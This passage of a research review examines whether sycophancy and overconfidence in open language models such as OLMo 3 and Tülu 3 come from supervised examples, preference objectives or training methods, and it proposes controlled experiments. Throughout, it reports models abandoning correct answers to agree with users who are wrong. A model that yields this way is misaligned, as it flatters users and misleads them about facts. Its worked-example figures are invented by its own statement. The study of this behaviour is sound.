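Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two studies worded and placed their objections. Every rebuttal in SycEval includes a specific answer for the model to adopt. The mildest is "I don't think that's correct" followed by the wrong answer, and others add claimed expertise, an argument or an invented paper. Half of the rebuttals appear as a note before the question in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to defend.

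When Blank and colleagues tried six objections that named a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, as Yang and colleagues would have expected. Under Yang and colleagues' scoring method, the SFT model's sycophancy was 101% of the DPO model's when the user named an answer, but only 40% when the user didn't.

A rate of 97.5% left little room for an increase. Tülu 3 started lower, and training it on delta pairs raised its rate from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user named no answer but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user named one. A single sycophancy score would obscure these opposite changes by combining them.

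A third study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), was designed to separate these behaviours. It tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in its prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Most of the base models that could be tested this way rarely dropped an answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every tuned model did so more than its base. In Tülu 3, this behaviour had appeared by the SFT stage, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, it increased at every stage.

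Both 2026 studies found that Tülu 3 yielded less after its official DPO stage, and that OLMo 3 yielded more. They differ on how much OLMo 3 changed. Its yielding rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8% in one study and from 12.5% to 31.6% in the other. The different starting rates explain only part of that gap, since the odds of yielding were multiplied by 1.15 in the first case and by 3.2 in the second.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Blank and colleagues kept only the 1,032 of 14,042 questions that all 49 of their checkpoints, including models with a billion weights or fewer, had answered correctly. These were mostly simple factual questions, on which even a weak model should be confident. Yang and colleagues used whatever questions each checkpoint got right, so the set changed from stage to stage. They also allowed replies of up to 756 tokens, enough to redo a calculation, whereas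 Blank and colleagues allowed ten. Lee found that such limits can change how often a model yields. Nobody has tested OLMo 3 on both sets of questions with the same objections and the same reply limit, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, complicate the idea that a training stage either adds the behaviour or inherits it. They tested 741 checkpoints of 30 models, including OLMo 3 7B. In each test, they wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question for it, then had a user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

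In OLMo 3, this excess jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps late in the original training, when the developers began mixing in instruction data. The later stages of the Instruct version, which Blank and colleagues studied, lowered it by about 15 points or less overall. This suggests that preference training inherited this model's readiness to yield. But Huang and Cai also recorded which of their 240 questions moved the model most, and this pattern hardly existed before tuning. After accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure, using the SFT checkpoint's pattern to predict the finished model's removed 53% of the remaining error, and using the DPO checkpoint's removed 92%. DPO therefore did much to determine which questions the model would yield on.

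As with text-davinci-002, a habit that SFT passes on may have begun in another model's preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data in these recipes. Their paper's title is easier to defend in a narrower sense, because the delta pairs that did most to make OLMo 3 yield contain no human preferences, only a developer's decision about which model's answers to prefer.

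### Data, loss and optimiser

Under the strict definition, both main controls are evidence for the objective. The label swap changed only the data. Replacing DPO with SFT on the preferred answers changed the loss, which is also part of the objective. Despite its name, "contrastive training" describes the objective, because the contrast is in what the loss scores. Blank and colleagues never changed the optimiser while holding the data and the loss fixed, so their results can't show how much the optimiser matters.

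Tülu 3 is a cleaner comparison than OLMo 3. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, DPO with the official data lowered the model's response to bare objections, while DPO with delta pairs written for the same prompts more than doubled it. The effect depended on the preference data, so sycophancy can't be attributed simply to DPO or to SFT.

The argument for the objective covers only the prompts in the training set, though, and those hardly ever included a user disputing an answer. Whether a change learned on ordinary requests carries over to objections depends on the network, and perhaps on the training method too. Yielding also grew with the number of delta pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 to 33.0% with 100,000. Each run made a single pass through its data, so more pairs also meant more updates, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

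### Right corrections

Yielding more often would be welcome if the model also accepted more valid corrections. SycEval tests this by offering the right answer whenever a model's first answer was wrong. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results before and after preference training.

| Model and questions | Right answers dropped | Right corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, all | 60.5% → 63.8% | 76.4% → 71.2% |
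| OLMo 3, mathematics | 46.9% → 53.5% | 38.1% → 40.4% |
| OLMo 3, medicine | 86.7% → 82.2% | 85.3% → 77.0% |
| Tülu 3, all | 50.9% → 45.1% | 70.0% → 78.5% |
| SmolLM3, all | 53.4% → 48.0% | 77.1% → 74.1% |

Overall, DPO made OLMo 3 slightly more likely to drop right answers and slightly less likely to accept right corrections, so a model can become more sycophantic and more contrarian in the same stage of training. In mathematics, it dropped more right answers, with no clear change in how it responded to corrections. In medicine, it dropped fewer right answers, but the share of right corrections that failed to change its answer rose from 14.7% to 23.0%. Tülu 3 dropped fewer right answers and accepted more right corrections.

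These changes are small, and each question produced eight rebuttals, so the results are less certain than if every rebuttal came from a different question. The set of wrong answers also changed between stages. If DPO helped OLMo 3 answer the easier questions correctly, the remaining wrong answers would be harder to correct.

Inflated confidence should also make a model harder to correct. Yao and colleagues measured confidence as the gap in log-probability between a model's answer and its second choice, and found that tuning made the typical gap two to twenty times as large. But when a user replied with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, most of the tuned models gave up answers with a large gap about as readily as those with a small one. A model's response to disagreement may therefore depend less on its overconfidence than on the habits it has learned for handling disputes.

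The label-swapped model looks contrarian because it almost never changed its answer after a bare objection. Blank and colleagues tested only questions it had answered correctly, so nobody measured whether it also rejects correct corrections. It might well repeat a mistake when told only that it was wrong. But when a user named a wrong option, it accepted that option 81.7% of the time, so a user who supplied the right answer would probably often have corrected it.

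## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Blank and colleagues changed the data and the loss but not the optimiser. Bereket and Leskovec changed the algorithm, but no user in their experiments disagreed with the model. To separate the explanations, a team would have to start from one model, vary the objective and the method independently, and test the resulting models' confidence and responses to correction. The design that follows is a proposal, and the numbers in its worked examples are invented unless they are credited to a named study.

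### Four objectives and five methods

Every run could start from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, since its base model is also public. The runs would all use the same prompts and β. Most prompts would be factual questions with known answers. In the rest, a user would dispute an earlier answer and be right half the time. These disputes are included because training can't favour a good or a bad way of handling them unless the objective scores them.

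| Objective | DPO | PPO | RLOO | GRPO without the division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: score from an ordinary reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced preference: the same, with confident wording neutralised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proper scoring: correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

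The team would neutralise confident wording by rewriting both answers in each comparison in an unhedged and a hedged version, then training the reward model on all four pairings with the original label. Tone would then not predict which answer the judges preferred. The correction by Leng and colleagues instead trained the reward model to favour high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones.

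All 18 combinations would ask the model for an answer followed by a percentage, even where the reward ignores the percentage. Every model would therefore practise stating its confidence, whereas only one of the two models that Damani and colleagues compared did so.

For DPO to share an objective with the other methods, its pairs should come from the SFT model's own answers, and the winner of each pair should be drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities from the reward model's scores. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of the time. If the higher-scoring answer always won, DPO's loss would keep falling as the gap between the two answers grew without limit, which amounts to training on a much larger difference in reward.

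The reinforcement-learning methods need matching too. GRPO usually handles its KL penalty differently from the others, so the team should subtract the penalty from the reward in all four. Bereket and Leskovec also show that, with G answers per prompt, GRPO without the division produces advantages that are on average (G − 1)/G times the true ones. With four answers, its updates are three-quarters the size of RLOO's. Once the team corrects for this, the two methods are almost the same, so any large difference between their results would suggest noise.

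Several teams have already covered parts of this table. Bereket and Leskovec ran a version of the bottom row, using a logarithmic score. Xie and colleagues compared three methods from one checkpoint but gave each a different objective. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) varied the reward along a spectrum, and models tended to be relatively overconfident near one end and relatively underconfident near the other. Some badly designed rewards also reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions, so a team should report accuracy by difficulty.

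Two older studies trained models with reinforcement learning and varied the preference model but not the algorithm. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, started two 175-billion-parameter models from the same snapshot. The one whose preference data favoured doing "what's best for humanity" expressed much less desire for power. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), training against a second preference model increased two kinds of sycophancy, with no clear trend in a third.

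### Starting from the base model

If supervised examples are the main cause, a model trained without them should stay better calibrated. To test this, the team would train the OLMo 3 base model directly with the preference reward, using a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format. It would then compare this model with the SFT checkpoint and with the model trained from that checkpoint.

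A difference between the two trained models wouldn't prove that confident examples caused it, because checkpoints can differ in how readily they learn. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

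Two SFT runs would test the idea more directly. Both would use the same questions and answers, but one would keep the original flat wording and the other would add hedges to answers that the base model often gets wrong. If the model learns a confident voice, the first model should state more confidence than the second. If the lack of doubt in the training task matters more, the two models' token probabilities should be similar.

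### Reweighting the starting model's answers

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can fail. The target distribution may be bad, or training may approximate it poorly. The formula for the optimal policy, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, lets a team examine the target without training the chat model.

The team samples many answers to a prompt from the SFT model, scores each with the reward r, weights it by exp(r/β), and divides each weight by the total. The weighted share of answers with some property, such as a flat tone, estimates how often the optimal policy would produce it. If false certainty is more common in the reweighted answers than in the unweighted ones, the objective is responsible for that increase, because the SFT model has had no further training. Any additional increase in the trained model suggests that the method contributes too.

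Suppose the SFT model's replies to a question fall into four kinds, and the reward model gives one point for being right and one for sounding sure. With β at 1, the results might be as follows.

| Reply | SFT model | Reward | exp(r/β) | Reweighted | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, flat | 25% | 2 | 7.39 | 54.8% | 62% |
| Right, hedged | 35% | 1 | 2.72 | 28.2% | 18% |
| Wrong, flat | 10% | 1 | 2.72 | 8.1% | 13% |
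| Wrong, hedged | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 8.9% | 7% |
| Share of wrong answers that are flat | 25% | | | 48% | 65% |

The share of wrong answers with a flat tone rises by 40 percentage points in the trained model, 23 from the objective and 17 from the method. With the balanced reward, wrong answers would score zero whatever their tone, so the reweighted share would stay at 25% and any rise in the trained model would come from the method.

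When the reply is a single letter, the team doesn't need to sample. It can multiply the SFT model's probability for each of the four letters by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives the target's token probabilities exactly. The same calculation works for replies to a user who disagrees, with "keeps the answer" and "changes the answer" replacing "flat" and "hedged".

This differs from best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, many papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling", but true rejection sampling accepts each answer with a probability that depends on its weight. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it picks the top answer whether it leads by 0.01 points or by five. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) is a precedent for aiming at the actual target,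 since it drew preference pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia came close to running this control for sycophancy. They note that earlier work often leaves it unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or a combination is responsible. They applied best-of-N to an SFT model and also tested a published PPO model made from the same checkpoint. The PPO model was more sycophantic than the SFT model, but it seems to have learned from a different reward model, so the two results can't show how much the reward and the algorithm each contributed.

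In another case, selection and training had opposite effects. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 100 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When they used the reward model Starling-RM to select the highest-scoring comments, sycophancy fell as the number of candidates grew. Yet Starling-LM, an existing version of OpenChat-3.5 trained against the same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the original.

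By the logic of the control, that result points to the training method. But the difference was marginal, and Starling-LM may have learned the behavior from other kinds of prompts and generalized it to poems. A fair comparison therefore needs new prompts of the same kind as those used in training. The choice of reward model also matters, because selecting comments with a different one, UltraRM, made the comments on 300 poems more sycophantic.

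### Where reweighting fails

The main practical limit is how small β can be. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then n weighted answers carry about as much information as n·exp(−s²/β²) ordinary ones. For 1,000 weighted answers, that is equivalent to about 368 ordinary answers when β equals s, but only 18 when β is half of s. When β is a quarter of s, a few answers take nearly all the weight and the estimate is useless. The main experiment should therefore use a fairly strong penalty, with β close to s, although developers may optimize the reward much more strongly than this.

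For lower values of β, the team could sample from the trained model instead and weight each answer by π_ref·exp(r/β)/π, since it can compute both models' probabilities. This works well if the trained model is close to the target, but it misses answers that the trained model almost never gives.

Rare answers with very high rewards cause a related problem, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also describe. Suppose one answer in 10,000 scores ten points above all the others, with β at 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about 22,000, which gives it a probability of 69%. A sample of 1,000 answers would miss it nine times out of ten, and the team would blame the method for behaviour that the objective favours. Long answers make this worse because they can differ in so many ways, so replies should be short, perhaps one sentence and a percentage.

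Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that it learns only from confidence values that the model samples. If the SFT model almost never states less than 80%, even a proper scoring rule will have trouble teaching it to say 60%. Poor calibration in the bottom row of the design could then come from the supervised examples, so the team should record which percentages the SFT model uses before training it further.

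This experiment needs a KL penalty even when the reward is plain correctness, because without one there is no reweighted target to compare with. A narrow range of answers alone isn't evidence against the method. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that in common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal rewards for right answers, the target itself tends to concentrate its probability.

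Finally, the network may be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can happen when β is small, and that training then drifts towards policies that give nearly the same answer every time. In that case, the excess over the reweighted answers comes partly from the network's limits, and a different algorithm might not remove it.

The team could check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the SFT model to imitate the reweighted answers. If the copy states about 48% of its wrong answers flatly, as in the example, the network can represent that part of the target, and the algorithm probably caused the trained model's 65%. If the copy is also near 65%, the reweighting control can't settle the question.

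### Random and inverted rewards

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed training models with random rewards and with an exactly inverted helpfulness reward. They wanted to know whether signs of agentic behaviour come from the particular reward or from RLHF in general. The same controls would work for overconfidence.

The program would draw each random reward from a list of real scores, regardless of the answer, so the rewards keep their usual spread. The SFT model is then the best policy under the KL penalty, so any consistent change in confidence points to the training method.

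Each condition in these experiments needs many runs, because a single run, or the best of several, could be misleading. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint 16 times on a fixed set of its own answers with random rewards. Its accuracy on arithmetic rose by 13.7 points on average, but by 43.5 points in the best run. A slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same answers and rewards, gained 2.9 points on average.

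The inverted reward changes the sign of every score. In the worked example, this would lower the target's share of flat wrong answers from 25% to 11%. If the method adds certainty regardless of the reward, the trained model's share should end up above 11%.

The comparison is easier in log-odds, where the target moves by +1 with the ordinary reward and by −1 with the inverted one. Suppose training takes the share to 65% with the ordinary reward and to 20% with the inverted one, which are changes of +1.72 and −0.29 in log-odds. Half the difference between them is 1.00, which matches the effect of the reward in the formula. Their average, +0.72, is the push towards certainty common to both runs. The two effects won't separate this cleanly with real rewards, but an average well above zero would still be evidence for a bias in the method.

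Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, a form of inverted reward, and this badly damaged the model's accuracy. The team running the experiment should therefore keep the penalty strong and decide in advance what proportion of unreadable answers would disqualify a run.

### What to measure

The two outcomes are the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and the calibration of stated percentages. For both, the team should report ECE, along with average confidence minus accuracy to show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It should also report the AUC and the spread of confidence. When Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone, the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which leaves less room to tell good answers from bad.

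Experiments on models that reason before they answer need to measure confidence at a fixed point. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's judgements of the student's own text, confidence is useful early but can later become higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The ranking of two methods could therefore change depending on where the team measures confidence.

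The third outcome is how often the model accepts corrections, measured separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. Each user would just say the model is wrong in one test, name an answer in another and give evidence in a third, with the same limit on the length of the reply. Suppose a model accepts 70% of right corrections and 40% of wrong ones before training, and 50% and 20% afterwards. It has become less willing to accept corrections but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. If it instead accepted 50% and 40% after training, it would have become more contrarian but no less sycophantic.

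### What each view predicts

The table gives the result that each explanation would predict if it were the whole story.

| Test | Objective | Method | Supervised examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model against base model | Small difference | Small difference | SFT model much more certain |
| Reweighted SFT answers, preference reward | About as certain as the trained model | Much less certain than the trained model | Close to the SFT model, which is already too certain |
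| Balanced reward in place of the ordinary one | Most of the rise disappears | The rise remains | Little rise to remove |
| Different algorithms, same reward | Similar results | Large differences | Similar results |
| Random reward | No consistent change | Certainty rises | Little change |
| Inverted reward | Certainty falls as far as the target does | Certainty falls less, or rises | Little change |
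| Preference reward, straight from the base model | Certainty rises in line with the reward | Certainty rises with some algorithms | Model stays better calibrated than one that had SFT |
| Acceptance of right corrections | Falls only if the reward favours standing firm | Falls with some algorithms under the same reward | Already low after SFT |

Mixed results are likely, and overconfidence and contrarianism needn't have the same cause. The reward might explain most of the stated confidence, while the SFT data explains how the model treats a user who disagrees. An effect might also appear only in one combination. For example, when GRPO is used with a proper scoring rule, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards might cause overconfidence that the scoring rule would otherwise prevent.

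### Making the runs comparable

Two algorithms can look different merely because one has moved the model further from the SFT model. The team should save checkpoints throughout each run and compare the algorithms at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. It should also compare them at the same average reward, because models at the same KL divergence can have different rewards. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence without improving the model's true quality.

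In the worked example, the average reward is 0.95 for the SFT model, 1.46 for the target (the reweighted answers) and 1.55 for the trained model. Divergence from the SFT model is 0.24 for the target and 0.38 for the trained model. After subtracting the penalty for divergence, the trained model scores 1.17 on the full objective and the target scores 1.22, so the trained model has overshot the optimum and is too certain. A model that had stopped early would have less reward and less divergence than the target.

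Answer length affects several of these measurements. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a model that writes more appears to have moved further even if the divergence per token is the same. Reward models may also give longer answers higher scores, and longer answers have more room for hedges. The simplest remedy is to cap the length in training and testing, then compare answers of similar length.

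Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template can raise confidence by itself, so the team should test every model on each question both with the template and with a plain prompt. For the correction tests, the team could also write the same first answer into the conversation for every model, so that the dispute is identical regardless of how each model would have answered.

### How many questions and how many runs

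Suppose the team wants to detect a difference of five percentage points between two models that each drop about 30% of their right answers. The usual formula for the number of questions per arm (that is, for each model) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 questions. For rates of 27.5% and 32.5%, it gives about 1,310. Roughly 1,350 questions per arm is therefore reasonable.

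Each outcome uses only some of the questions. If a model is right 65% of the time, the team needs about 2,080 questions to obtain 1,350 right answers to challenge, and nearly 3,900 to obtain 1,350 wrong ones to correct. Raising several objections to the same answer helps less than adding questions, because the replies will tend to be similar. To test whether the reward's effect differs by five points between two algorithms, the team would need about twice as many questions per arm, because that comparison combines the noise from four models.

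Adding more questions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose repeated runs of the same combination differ by a standard deviation of three points, and the choice of questions adds independent error with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about eight runs per arm, or 144 for the full table, not counting the controls.

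A smaller version could start with the reweighting control, which requires no training of the chat model. If the reweighted answers were no more certain than the originals, the team would know that the preference reward wasn't directly raising certainty on those prompts. The team could then run only the ordinary and balanced preference rewards with DPO, RLOO and standard GRPO, which would take 48 runs.
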